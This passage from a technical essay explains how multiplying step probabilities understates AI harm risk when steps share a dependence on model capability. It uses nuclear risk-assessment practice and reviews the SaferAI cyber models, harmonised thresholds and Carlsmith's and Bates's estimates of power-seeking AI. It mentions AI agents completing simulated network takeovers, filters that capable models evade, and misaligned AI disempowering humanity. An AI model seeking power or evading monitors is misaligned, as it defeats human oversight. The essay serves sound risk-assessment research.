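R can also fall below 1 in an AND chain, as it did earlier when one step got harder and the other easier. Suppose the criminals attack the company's network with the same AI model that the company uses to monitor it. An attack step succeeds with probability 0.9 if the model is capable and 0.011 if not. The safeguard fails with probability 0.02 if the model is capable and 0.11 if not.

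The marginal probability is 0.1 that the attack step succeeds and 0.101 that the safeguard fails, and their product is 0.0101. The true probability of both is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.0111 × 0.11, or 0.0029. R is 0.29, so multiplying overstates the risk by a factor of 3.5, because the safeguard is least likely to fail when the attack is most likely to succeed.

One such safeguard doesn't keep the error small on a longer route. With the safeguard, R is 1.6 for two attack steps but 14 for three, because the attack steps still share their dependence on capability. Without it, R for three attack steps would be 73. Nearly all successful attacks involve a capable model, and the safeguard's failure rate for such a model is 0.02, about a fifth of its marginal failure rate. The safeguard therefore reduces R by a factor of about five.

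Whether a real safeguard behaves like this depends on who benefits from better models. A monitoring tool probably improves if the defender can adopt the new model as soon as the attackers do. A filter gets worse if more capable models can evade it more easily, and its failure then counts as one more step that capability makes easier. Swapping the safeguard's two probabilities, so that it fails 11% of the time against a capable model and 2% otherwise, raises R for the three-step attack from 14 to about 280. An analyst therefore needs to determine whether capability strengthens or weakens each safeguard before relying on it to offset the error.

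### Why nuclear plant totals barely move

Nuclear engineers have calculated the effect of state-of-knowledge correlation for whole plants, and it is usually small. EPRI reports that in several sample models the correlation raised the core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per year, by less than 10%. This may seem inconsistent with the large values of R for individual cut sets.

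The explanation is that R for a whole tree is approximately a weighted average of the R of its cut sets:

R for the tree ≈ w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

Each weight w is a cut set's share of the total the analyst gets by multiplying marginals. The approximation works as long as two cut sets rarely occur together. If only 2% of the total comes from cut sets with an R of 7.1, and the rest have an R of 1, the total rises by about 12%.

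Assuming lognormal distributions, EPRI gives rough limits on how much of the total can come from correlated cut sets before the total shifts by 10%.

| Error factor | Limit with two correlated events per cut set | Limit with three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 3% |
| 5 | 8% | 1% |
| 10 | 2% | Well under 1% |

*How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* (Choi, 2017) gives two reasons why real plants usually stay within such limits. Many kinds of failure contribute to core damage, so cut sets with correlated events make up only a small part of the total. Plants also collect data on their own equipment, which reduces the number of components whose failure rates are estimated from the same pooled data.

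EPRI adds that models often already include common-cause failures of the same components, and that these failures tend to contribute more than the correlation does. The NRC still tells analysts to include both, because accounting for one does not account for the other.

Leaks past valves in series are an exception. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Interfacing Systems LOCA Frequency* (Kim, Park and Jang, 2014) examines accidents in South Korea's standard reactors in which high-pressure coolant breaks through closed valves into low-pressure pipes. The coolant must get past three check valves on one kind of route and two motor-operated valves on the other. Either route also requires one further failure.

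| Route and data | Frequency per year without the correlation | With it | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three check valves, existing data | 1.15 × 10⁻¹² | 2.29 × 10⁻¹¹ | 19.9 |
| Two motor-operated valves, existing data | 1.77 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.06 × 10⁻⁷ | 285.9 |
| Three check valves, newer data | 2.74 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.28 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.20 |
| Two motor-operated valves, newer data | 1.26 × 10⁻¹² | 5.48 × 10⁻¹² | 4.33 |

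The shorter chain has the larger error because Kim and colleagues used an error factor of 50 for the motor-operated valves. With that error factor, the formula for two lognormal events gives 285.9. The newer data use a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 0.3 for the same valves, and the gamma formula gives 1 + 1/0.3, or 4.33.

The 286 may be too high, because it depends on an assumed error factor of 50, which makes the lognormal's upper tail extremely long. If the assumed rupture rate of about 1 in 1,800 per valve per year is the mean, roughly two-thirds of the average squared rate comes from rates above one rupture per valve per year, which are not credible for a working plant. Leaving those rates out lowers R to about 100. The choice of data also changed the frequency itself by a factor of more than 1,000, so it caused more disagreement than the correlation did.

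An AI harm tree is probably more like the valves than the whole plant. In a tree built to estimate harm from one AI model, most routes depend on that model several times, so cut sets with a large R make up most of the total. The reassuring results for whole plants would apply only to a broader tree in which most routes involve no AI, such as one for all cyberattacks on a company.

Even then, the reassurance applies only to the total risk. EPRI warns that the effect can be much greater when engineers estimate how a proposed change would alter the risk, because the answer may depend on a small group of correlated cut sets. Deciding whether to release a model requires the same kind of estimate. If AI-assisted routes make up 2% of a company's estimated risk and have an R of 73, correcting them multiplies the total by about 2.4 but the part that the decision affects by 73.

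### Cut sets that screening removes

A large fault tree can have far more cut sets than an analyst wants to keep, so the software usually discards any whose estimated frequency is below a cut-off. In the procedure the NRC describes, the software first finds the cut sets using mean values, then carries the uncertainty through those it kept. The NRC warns that ignoring the correlation in the first step can lead the software to discard cut sets that matter.

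Suppose a tree has two cut sets. The first has five capability-dependent steps with the two-state numbers, and multiplying their marginals gives 0.00001. The second has two unrelated equipment failures with probability 0.1 each, which gives 0.01. With a cut-off of 0.0001, the software drops the first cut set and reports a total of 0.01. The dropped cut set's true probability is 0.059, and the true total is 0.068.

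Later calculations cannot correct this. An analyst who runs the mixture model on the remaining cut set will get 0.01 again and may conclude that uncertainty about capability makes no difference. Screening by the product also removes long chains first, because every extra step lowers the product, and the product is most misleading for long chains of capability-driven steps.

Checking only the most important cut sets has the same weakness. Under the nuclear industry's standard, a cut set is significant if it belongs to the group that makes up the top 95% of the total or if it contributes more than 1% by itself. The NRC asks analysts to determine whether the correlation matters in significant cut sets. In the example, the five-step route contributes only 0.1% of the total when ranked by products, so it would fail both tests, even though it is six times as likely as the other cut set.

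A safer screen uses the ceiling on R. The analyst takes the smallest marginal probability among the capability-driven steps as the probability of the whole group, and multiplies it only by the probabilities of steps independent of the group. This gives 0.1 for the five-step route, far above the cut-off. The screen keeps many cut sets that don't matter, but it can't remove one whose true probability is above the cut-off.

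## Do published AI risk models make this error?

As written, the main published models mostly don't make this error. They multiply the probability of each step given that the earlier steps succeeded, and by the chain rule that product is exact. The result can still be too low if the people who supply the numbers don't fully allow for those earlier successes, or if a simulation treats linked quantities as independent.

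The table compares four models. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, developed a general method and applied it to cyberattacks. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) proposed a formula with three broad stages. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the probabilities of an attack's phases as part of a proposal for common danger thresholds across AI companies. The researcher Joe Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six stages in a 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe.

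| Model | What each step's probability assumes | How it treats capability | Why the product could still be too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's method | Earlier success and a benchmark level | Fixed at one level at a time | One benchmark score can go with different real-world abilities |
| Wisakanto and colleagues' formula | The previous stage has happened | As a yes-or-no event | Models that have the capability differ in strength |
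| Harmonised thresholds, cyber | Earlier success | Fixed at the level of a tested model | The numbers may not fully allow for earlier success |
| Carlsmith's report | Earlier stages have happened | Averaged within each estimate | Forecasters may update too little |

### SaferAI's method

Murray and colleagues set out the method in December 2025. The analyst builds each scenario from four quantities: how many groups attempt the attack, how often each group tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does. The analyst then splits the chance of success into steps and estimates all these values for attackers who get no real help from AI.

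Next, experts estimate the steps again at about five capability levels, each marked by the hardest benchmark task the model can reliably solve (more than nine times in ten). Murray and colleagues encourage experts to consider what such a model could do beyond the skills in the task. For each level, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between them.

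A simulation combines the answers. It fits a beta distribution to each expert's estimate of each step. In every run it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every step from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values along each route.

Suppose one expert gives each of three steps a probability of 0.1 and another gives each 0.5. If each run uses one expert's answers for all three steps, the average probability for the whole route is 0.063. If each run mixes the two experts' answers at random, the average falls to 0.027, because mixing amounts to assuming that an expert who is right about one step is no more likely to be right about the next.

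### Where the error can return

The large errors described in earlier sections came from averaging each step's probability over weak and strong models before multiplying. SaferAI's experts don't do this, because each of their answers assumes a single benchmark level. An analyst who is unsure of the level can multiply the steps at each level first, then average the results.

But a benchmark level is only a stand-in for capability. Suppose a single expert thinks there is a 50% chance that skill on the benchmark carries over to real networks. If it does, each of three steps has probability 0.5, and if it doesn't, each has probability 0.1. The correct probability of all three steps is again 0.063, but if the expert gives 0.3 for every step, the simulation's average is 0.027. Drawing from one expert at a time doesn't help, because the simulation still draws that expert's steps separately. The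 expert's confidence intervals don't help either, because the average product of independent draws is the product of their means.

The expert could avoid the error by assuming the earlier steps succeeded when estimating each later one, which would give 0.43 for the second step and 0.48 for the third. SaferAI asks experts to do this, but it is uncertain whether they manage it, because people may update too little on successes they only imagine.

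Murray and colleagues mention two ways to represent shared causes directly. One is a common parent node, a variable such as the attacker's skill on which several steps depend. The other is a copula, a function that links the steps without changing their individual probabilities. They decided against these more advanced methods in their cyber example for simplicity, but the paper is not entirely consistent on this, since a later passage has common parents handling attacker skill. They also list assuming independence as a limitation, noting that more groups would presumably attempt an attack that is more likely to succeed, but the model does not measure this link.

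The doubt about carry-over grows once a benchmark is saturated (the best models solve nearly all of it), because models that can do more than the hardest task requires all get the same score. By July 2026 this had happened to Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in SaferAI's cyber models. Anterola and colleagues rejected it as a risk indicator because top models solved about 93% of its tasks. Setting the risk model to "solves everything on Cybench" now leaves a wide range of possible capability, and all the steps tied to that benchmark share this uncertainty.

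Using two benchmarks can also introduce the error. SaferAI's network has a separate starting node for each benchmark, and an analyst can either fix the score or give it a probability distribution. Fixing both scores avoids the error. But if the analyst gives the scores independent distributions, the network represents one model's capability as two unrelated unknowns. With the two-state numbers and four steps, two tied to each benchmark, the result would be 0.0066 instead of 0.066.

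Murray and colleagues expect capability that testing misses to matter more than any other common cause. They write that if risk models included this possibility, its estimated probability would dominate every other parameter. This fits the earlier five-step example, in which a 1% chance of missed capability accounted for 99% of the joint probability.

### The nine cyber models

Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that groups attackers' actions under 14 aims, such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. An attack in these models succeeds only if every included step succeeds.

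In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. It was higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. None of the four quantities explained most of the increase across scenarios. In some, AI mainly added attackers or damage, and in others it mainly raised the chance of success.

Risk fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by top-tier states. The fall is probably partly an artefact of how the estimates were made. For eight of the nine scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced them by playing five cybersecurity experts. Its ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, and removing the long upper tail of a skewed range lowers the mean. The simulated experts also argued that current AI tools would hinder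 highly skilled attackers.

Human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part, each giving 50 estimates. The simulated experts' probabilities for individual steps were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were up to 70% lower. When multiplied together, the humans' estimates gave an increase in total risk that was in some cases more than ten times larger than the simulated experts' estimates gave.

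The human results also had a long upper tail. The mean was above the 75th percentile of the simulated outcomes, so a minority of runs with very high values accounted for much of the expected harm. A product has this kind of tail when its factors tend to be high together, as they will if some experts are more worried than others about everything. It can also have one when a single factor, such as damage, has a long tail.

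The error could still occur because the experts had to assume only that the previous step had succeeded. Murray and colleagues argue that this is enough, since a failure at any step ends the attack. That is true if the expert takes the assumption to mean that all the earlier steps succeeded too. An expert who considers only the previous step ignores the evidence from the other successes. With the firmer beta distribution from earlier (mean 0.1, a + b = 10), every step after the first would then have probability 0.18, and the probability of completing all five steps would be 0.00011 instead of 0.00050.

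The other detail is that the experts had to give one probability covering every instance of an action that an attacker may repeat many times in one attack, such as moving from machine to machine. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the first success makes later attempts easier, because the attacker can reuse the method. The experts therefore had to work out the combined probability of these dependent steps mentally.

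The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower probability of success for a more capable model. Where a curve dips like this, R could fall below 1. The dips are more likely noise than a real effect, since the more capable model was supposed to be able to do all the easier tasks too.

SaferAI's checks mostly concern individual numbers. In one test, the team secretly altered 3 of 12 baseline probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending them to a cybersecurity reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer, and an expert who can spot a wrong probability may still miss that several reasonable ones multiply to an unreasonable total. Murray and colleagues themselves advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

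### A formula with three stages

Murray and colleagues contrast their approach with that of Wisakanto and colleagues, who adapt the nuclear industry's risk assessment to AI and suggest this formula:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The formula is correct as written because each factor is conditional on the one before it. It also accounts only once for doubt about whether the capability exists, which avoids the mistake of the analyst who entered 0.1 for every step.

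The difficulty is that a capability that exists can be weak or strong. Suppose it exists with probability 0.2 and, if it exists, is equally likely to be weak or strong. People misuse the weak version with probability 0.1 and the strong version with probability 0.5. Misuse causes harm with probability 0.1 for the weak version and 0.7 for the strong one. Averaged over the two versions, the probability of misuse is 0.3 and the probability that misuse causes harm is 0.4. Multiplying these averages by 0.2 gives a 0.024 probability of harm.

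But strong versions attract more misuse, so five-sixths of the misused versions are strong. The probability of harm given misuse is therefore 0.6, and the correct answer is 0.036. The error is only a factor of 1.5, because only two of the probabilities depend on strength. It would probably disappear in practice, because Wisakanto and colleagues sort risks into bands that span orders of magnitude.

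A related problem affects safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. Some researchers assign a probability to each claim in the argument and combine them. Murray and colleagues note that simple ways of doing so often make the questionable assumption that the claims are independent. In this case, the error overstates the risk. If an argument needs ten claims and each has probability 0.95, multiplying gives 0.60 for the whole argument, but the true figure could be as high as 0.95 if the claims are either all true or all false.

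### The harmonised thresholds

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI mostly state thresholds in words, so they contain little to check for this error. For example, OpenAI's "High" level for cyber risk covers a model that can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anterola and colleagues try to translate such wording into expected harm per year, so that outsiders can compare companies.

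For each kind of attack, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage per success. They calculate the probability of success by multiplying the probabilities of completing each phase, assuming that all earlier phases succeeded. They correctly call this the chain rule, but in the same passage they list as a simplification that "cross-stage correlation is neglected". These statements can't both be fully true, because probabilities that really assume earlier success already include the correlation. Most likely, the formula calls for conditional probabilities, but the estimates used in it may not be conditional.

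Those numbers come from SaferAI's model of ransomware against small companies, and they multiply to 0.084 for mid-tier attackers. To test how much the product depends on the borrowed values, Anterola and colleagues vary the probabilities for two phases, moving through the network (0.50 to 0.80) and extracting data (0.70 to 0.95). The product then ranges from about 0.05 to 0.12.

Dependence between these two phases would matter little. If they were equally likely to be both at the bottom of their ranges or both at the top, R would be only 1.03, because multiplying probabilities this high can't understate the risk by much.

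The headline estimate doesn't multiply step probabilities. For mid-tier attackers, it relies on tests in which AI agents tried to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Because these results count complete attacks, they already reflect any dependence between the steps.

However, the gap between 0.60 and 0.084 does not measure R. The product covers ransomware, while the test covers taking over a network and gives every agent the same way in. The test also had only ten attempts, so the 95% interval for its six successes is wide, from about 0.26 to 0.88.

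Success also depended on the computing budget. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text an AI model processes) improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. In a risk model built from separate steps, the attacker's budget would be another unknown shared by all the steps.

Anterola and colleagues fix capability at the level of Mythos Preview and estimate that unrestricted public access would add about $68 billion a year in expected harm. They stress that the inputs are illustrative. Expected harm can be added across different kinds of attack even if they all depend on the same model, because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages. The total can still count a loss twice, for instance when stolen passwords lead to a ransomware attack.

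But an estimate that fixes capability describes the risk if the model is as capable as the tests suggest. It leaves out the chance that the model is more capable, which many decisions need to take into account. Anterola and colleagues postponed the simulation that would carry uncertainty through the calculation.

For biological weapons, they describe a chain of six stages but give no overall probability, because nobody has suitable data. They make the probability of each stage conditional on the attackers' level of skill and on success at the earlier stages. A team that has completed one stage requiring laboratory skill probably has the skill for the next, and they argue that the conditional probabilities account for this link. Later they say that whether experts' estimates would capture the link is a contested judgment.

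Knowing the attackers' skill would not remove uncertainty about the AI model. That uncertainty may currently affect only a few steps, because AI mainly helps with information, while physical work and hands-on skill limit the rest. Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory automation and biological design tools are weakening those limits. If they are right, more steps will depend on the same AI capability. In the two-state example, going from two such steps to five raises R from 8.1 to about 5,900.

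### Carlsmith's six stages

Carlsmith's report asks whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seeking power against its makers' wishes. Its six stages are that:

- people become able to build sufficiently advanced AI
- they have strong incentives to do so
- aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use
- some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do serious damage
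- this grows until humanity permanently loses control
- the outcome is an existential catastrophe

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each stage assuming the earlier ones had occurred, and multiplied these probabilities to get about 5%. He later raised the total to about 10%.

Multiplying the stages is valid because each probability is conditional on the earlier stages. The dispute is about whether anyone can estimate those conditional probabilities correctly. Critics of long chains of stages give two reasons to expect estimates that are too low. First, a few broad assumptions shape a person's view of every stage, and people asked to suppose that a surprising stage has happened seldom revise those assumptions. Second, each stage that goes against a forecaster's expectations is evidence for a worldview the forecaster doesn't hold, and it is hard to reason from such a view.

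Reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own estimates for the same stages, and these were positively correlated in 13 of the 15 pairs of stages, which is consistent with such shared assumptions. For example, reviewers who thought alignment would be hard also tended to think that misaligned AI would succeed in taking over. Someone who expects sudden jumps in AI ability has a reason to believe both.

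If each correlation were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, 13 or more of the 15 would be positive about 0.4% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because the correlations all come from the same small group of reviewers and each stage appears in five pairs. The pattern also doesn't show that any reviewer's own product of probabilities is wrong, since a pessimist and an optimist can each have updated correctly from one stage to the next.

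Some critics also object that catastrophe could happen without all six stages. For instance, people might lose control through the combined behaviour of many AI systems that are each well aligned. Multiplying the probabilities of the six stages leaves out such routes. This omission would also make the total too low, but it is a separate problem from dependence between stages.

### Bates's reanalysis

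Bates drew the opposite conclusion about long chains in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay he entered in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making body. He argued that forecasters had overestimated the risk by ignoring how uncertain each stage was. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. His questions followed Carlsmith's stages, but to fit the contest he assumed that advanced AI would be invented, dropped the 2070 deadline and excluded cases in which people deliberately used AI to cause the catastrophe.

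| Stage, assuming the earlier ones | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use advanced AI | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI gets inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
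| Product of the six | 18.7% |

The respondents also estimated the whole risk directly, and their average was 23.2%. Among the self-described experts, the direct estimate was 39.1% and the product was 29.6%. The direct estimates are higher than the products, which could be because people updated too little between stages or because they were thinking of routes outside the six stages.

Carlsmith's stages are too likely for multiplying them to produce a very large error. If someone gave the same six figures as marginal probabilities, ignoring the earlier stages, the true probability of all six happening could be at most 57%, the smallest figure, which is about three times the product. The dispute over these stages is therefore about factors of two or three, whereas an estimate for a chain of unlikely attack steps can be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

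Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one took the answer for every stage from a randomly chosen respondent and multiplied the six answers. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used this approach in 2018 to argue that the absence of visible alien civilisations is unsurprising. A single very low answer makes the whole product low, however high the other answers are, because no probability can exceed 1. About half of the simulated forecasts came out below 3%. The geometric mean of all 5,000, which gives low values much more influence than an ordinary mean does, was 1.6%, and Bates presented this as the best estimate of the risk.

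Choosing a different respondent for each stage removes any correlation between one person's answers. When readers objected, Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers and compared the results.

| How the six answers are chosen | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each from a random respondent | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| All from the same respondent | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The ordinary means give a value of R. Drawing every stage independently makes the average product equal to the product of the stage averages, while keeping each person's answers together gives the mixture. R is 17.3/9.6, or 1.8. It is approximate, partly because some respondents skipped questions. (The averages in the survey table multiply to 18.7%, not 9.6%, so they cannot be ordinary means.)

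The choice of mean mattered more than the dependence did. Using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean multiplies the answer by six or more. If each respondent's view is equally likely to be the correct one, the probability of catastrophe is the ordinary mean of their totals, 17.3%. The geometric mean can be a good way to pool forecasts from people who have each weighed all the evidence, but it is not an average over possible worlds.

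Bates conceded that correlation was the strongest argument against the method, but he defended it. He knew of no strong theoretical argument that any two stages were closely linked. The survey answers showed more correlation than chance would produce, but most of it involved the alignment stage. Merging some stages as if they were the same event made very low forecasts somewhat rarer but hardly changed the geometric mean. He also argued that an answer too low by about half would not invalidate the method, because estimates already vary by orders of magnitude.

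The last point is reasonable for Bates's purpose of showing how widely the risk might vary. The first is weaker, because Bates himself mentioned a suggested mechanism by which capability would affect three stages at once. AI that proves more revolutionary than expected would be more tempting to deploy, more likely to receive powerful inputs and harder to stop.

### Disagreement between people is a different quantity

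R in a harm tree depends on how unsure one analyst is about the model. The survey shows how answers differ between people, so it would be a mistake to use 1.8 as the inflation factor for uncertain AI capability.

Suppose all 42 respondents held the view in the two-state example and gave 0.1 for each of three steps, without assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded. Their answers would be identical, so choosing a random respondent for each step would change nothing, and the survey would give an R of 1 even though the true R was 73.

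The survey can also mislead in the other direction. Respondents may differ because some are generally gloomier, or because they understood "alignment" differently, which Bates reports happened. Such differences make a person's answers correlate, but they aren't evidence about AI. If the differences are mistakes, mixing the respondents may remove some of the noise.

Disagreement does count as uncertainty for a reader who has no view of their own and considers each respondent equally likely to be right. Such a reader should trust the pessimists more each time a stage happens. If one forecaster gives each of six stages a probability of 0.1 and another gives each 0.9, the reader should start with 0.5 for the first stage. If that stage happens, the pessimist becomes nine times as credible as the optimist, and the probability of the second stage rises to 0.82. The probability of all six is 0.27,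 compared with 0.016 from multiplying the averages.

But this covers only the uncertainty that shows up as disagreement between forecasters. It doesn't show each forecaster's own uncertainty about capability, because each gives only one number per stage. A survey could reveal that uncertainty by asking every respondent about the same stages at several fixed levels of capability, as SaferAI asks its experts to do.

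## How should the probability be computed instead?

The remedy is to average over capability only once, at the top of the tree:

1. Choose a handful of capability levels and give each a weight, which is the probability that the model is at that level. The weights add up to 1.
2. Estimate the probability of every step at every level.
3. At each level, put these probabilities through the whole tree to get the probability of the top event.
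4. Multiply each level's result by its weight and add up the results.

A step that has nothing to do with AI has the same probability at every capability level. If a safeguard improves with capability, its probability of failure is lower at higher levels. The calculation is otherwise the same as for any other step.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. The harm needs steps A, B and C, which are independent at each capability level.

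| Level | Weight | A | B | C | All three | Weight × all three | Share of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00001 | 0.000003 | 0.01% |
| Low | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 | 0.1% |
| Middle | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.0024 | 0.00048 | 1.5% |
| High | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.054 | 0.0081 | 26% |
| Top | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.448 | 0.0224 | 72% |

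The second-to-last column adds up to 0.031, the probability of the harm. Averaging each step's probability over the levels first gives marginals of 0.151, 0.105 and 0.1925. Their product is 0.0031, so R is 10.2.

The top level has 5% of the weight but accounts for 72% of the risk, so the result depends heavily on a weight that is hard to estimate. Lowering that weight to 1% and rescaling the others reduces the probability of harm to 0.013, while raising it to 10% increases the probability to 0.053. It therefore makes sense to publish the "all three" column along with the total, so that readers who disagree about the weights can substitute their own.

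The choice of levels also matters, because capability still varies within a level. If the analyst had merged the top two levels into one with weight 0.20, its average step probabilities would be 0.50, 0.40 and 0.54, and the total would be 0.022, which is 29% too low. Merging the bottom two levels changes the total by less than 0.1%. The levels should therefore be narrowest where the steps become likely.

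Step 3 uses the whole tree because the usual shortcut, adding up the cut sets, is accurate for rare events but overstates the probability at high capability, where these events aren't rare. Suppose the attacker has a second way of completing step A, just as likely as the first at each level and independent of it once capability is fixed. Adding the two resulting cut sets gives 0.90 at the top level, but the correct figure is 0.54, because a very capable model often succeeds both ways and the sum counts those cases twice. Over all levels, adding gives 0.062, while the correct figure is 0.041.

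### Doing it by simulation

Large trees usually need a simulation. Each run draws one value of θ, looks up every step's probability at that θ and calculates the probability of the top event. The average over all runs is the estimate. If the program instead draws a new θ for each step, the average will converge on the product of the marginals, 0.0031 in the example, and more runs won't correct the error.

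The nuclear version of this rule is to draw one value from the shared distribution in each run and use it for every event in a correlated group. Drawing separately for each event also makes the result look too certain. In the NRC's two-valve example, separate draws understate the variance by a factor of 51.

The number of runs matters more than usual because a few runs contribute most of the total. The NRC measures sampling error by the standard error, σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the results and n is the number of runs. In the five-level example, σ is about 0.098, three times the mean, so 10,000 runs give an estimate of 0.031 with a standard error of about 0.001. With 100 runs, the standard error would be about 0.01.

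A simulation is more likely to leave out rarer capability levels. If the analyst allows a 1% chance that testing has missed a large capability, 100 runs have a 37% chance of never drawing it. The NRC recommends Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts each distribution into slices of equal probability and draws once from every slice. With 100 slices, that would guarantee one draw from the top 1%. If there are only a few levels, the analyst can calculate the sum exactly without simulation.

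### What a capability test is worth

If testing rules out the top level, the weights on the other levels rise slightly so that they still sum to 1, and the probability of harm falls from 0.031 to 0.0091. R falls from 10.2 to 6.6, so multiplying is still a poor method, but less so than before.

An analyst who multiplies the marginal probabilities would undervalue this test. The product falls by 0.0017, from 0.0031 to 0.0014, while the true probability falls by 0.022, about thirteen times as much.

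Tests are seldom conclusive. If the test catches 90% of top-level models and never raises a false alarm, a model that passes has a 0.5% chance of being at the top level, and the probability of harm is 0.011. If the test catches only half, the probability of harm after a pass is 0.020. Most of the benefit of testing therefore depends on how well the test elicits what the model can do.

If the test instead shows that the model is at the top level, the probability of harm rises to 0.448. Averaging over both possible results gives 0.031 again, so testing lowers the expected risk only if someone acts on the result. A developer who would withhold a top-level model can remove 72% of the risk by running a conclusive test. A test that separates the lowest level from the next one up would reduce the risk very little, because the probability of harm is at most 1 in 10,000 at either level.

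### When experts cannot estimate each level

The table needs fifteen step probabilities instead of the three needed for the product. Real models are much larger. Murray and colleagues note that their models often contain tens of parameters, each needing estimates at five levels, so they spread the two rounds of questions over a longer period. Some experts may also have no clear idea what a given level means for their step.

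One alternative is to ask an expert for each step's probability given that the earlier steps succeeded. An expert who held the views in the table should answer 0.15 for A, 0.32 for B given A, and 0.64 for C given both, which multiply to 0.031. The chain rule works in any order, so an analyst can check the answers by asking again with the steps reversed. The same views give 0.19 for C, 0.27 for B given C, and 0.59 for A given both, which also multiply to about 0.03. If the two products are far apart, the expert has probably not updated enough on the earlier steps' success in at least one of the orders.

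Sequential answers can't be reused for other questions. Murray and colleagues say their network of such estimates gives the overall chance of a successful attack but can't support arbitrary inferences, such as the probability of one tactic given success in another. An analyst also couldn't use the three sequential numbers to work out what a capability test would change.

A new model can also require new estimates. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three layers of checks for AI agents, covering the plan, the surroundings and the physical execution. They calculate the chance that all three hold by multiplying the probability of each given the ones before it. They note that replacing the underlying language model means estimating all these probabilities again. With a table of capability levels,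 the analyst may be able to keep the step probabilities and change only the weights on the levels.

### Reporting a range

If experts can give only marginals, the analyst can report a range from the product to the smallest marginal. In the example this runs from 0.0031 to 0.105, a factor of 34. The upper end always holds. The product is a valid lower end only under certain conditions:

- No step gets harder as capability rises.
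- At a fixed capability level, success at some steps doesn't make the others less likely.
- The marginals are averages over everything the analyst considers possible, including capability that testing may have missed.

The second condition fails if, for example, a successful break-in sets off an alarm and the defenders block the later steps. Without these conditions, the lower end is the sum of the marginals minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. Bensalem and colleagues use this bound for their safety layers, where it works well because each layer should hold nearly all the time. If three layers each hold with probability 0.99, the probability that all three hold is at least 0.97. The bound doesn't help with three steps that each have probability 0.1, because it is then zero.

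The bounds change slightly for a tree with OR gates. Under the same conditions, the probability of the top event is at least the product for the likeliest cut set. It is at most the smallest marginal probability in each cut set, summed over the cut sets, and it can't exceed the probability of any event that all the cut sets share. If every basic event has probability 0.1, the range for the extortion tree is 0.001 to 0.1. The two-state calculation gave 0.080.

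Ranges like this can be too wide to be much use to a regulator. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* calculates the failure probability of its pressure tank under several assumptions. If all the events are independent, the probability is between 2.95 and 4.05 in 100,000. If nothing is known about their dependence, it is between 2.5 and 19 in 100,000. In a second version of the calculation, the chance that the tank meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 is at least 97% if the events are independent, but could be anything from 0 to 100% if their dependence is unknown.

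The range is most useful when it lies entirely on one side of a threshold. If the highest acceptable probability of harm were 0.2, the analyst could tell that the example is acceptable from the smallest marginal, 0.105, without estimating a distribution over capability. If the limit were 0.01, the range would include it, and the analyst would have to do the full calculation, because the correct figure is three times that limit even though the product meets it.

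### When nuclear regulators require the correction

The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (NUREG-1855, 2009) sets out when analysts must allow for state-of-knowledge correlation in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the industry's term for this kind of plant study. The latest version, Revision 1 (March 2017), distinguishes three grades of analysis, called capability categories ("capability" here means the study's capability, not θ).

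| Grade | If the correlation is unimportant in significant cut sets | If it is important |
|---|---|---|
| I | A point estimate, calculated from one value per event | Same as grade II |
| II | Multiply the mean values | Simulate the significant cut sets, with shared draws |
| III | Simulate all retained cut sets, with shared draws | Same |

At every grade, the analyst has to find out whether the correlation matters. The NRC observes that checking can be as much work as including the correlation, and prefers that analysts simply include it.

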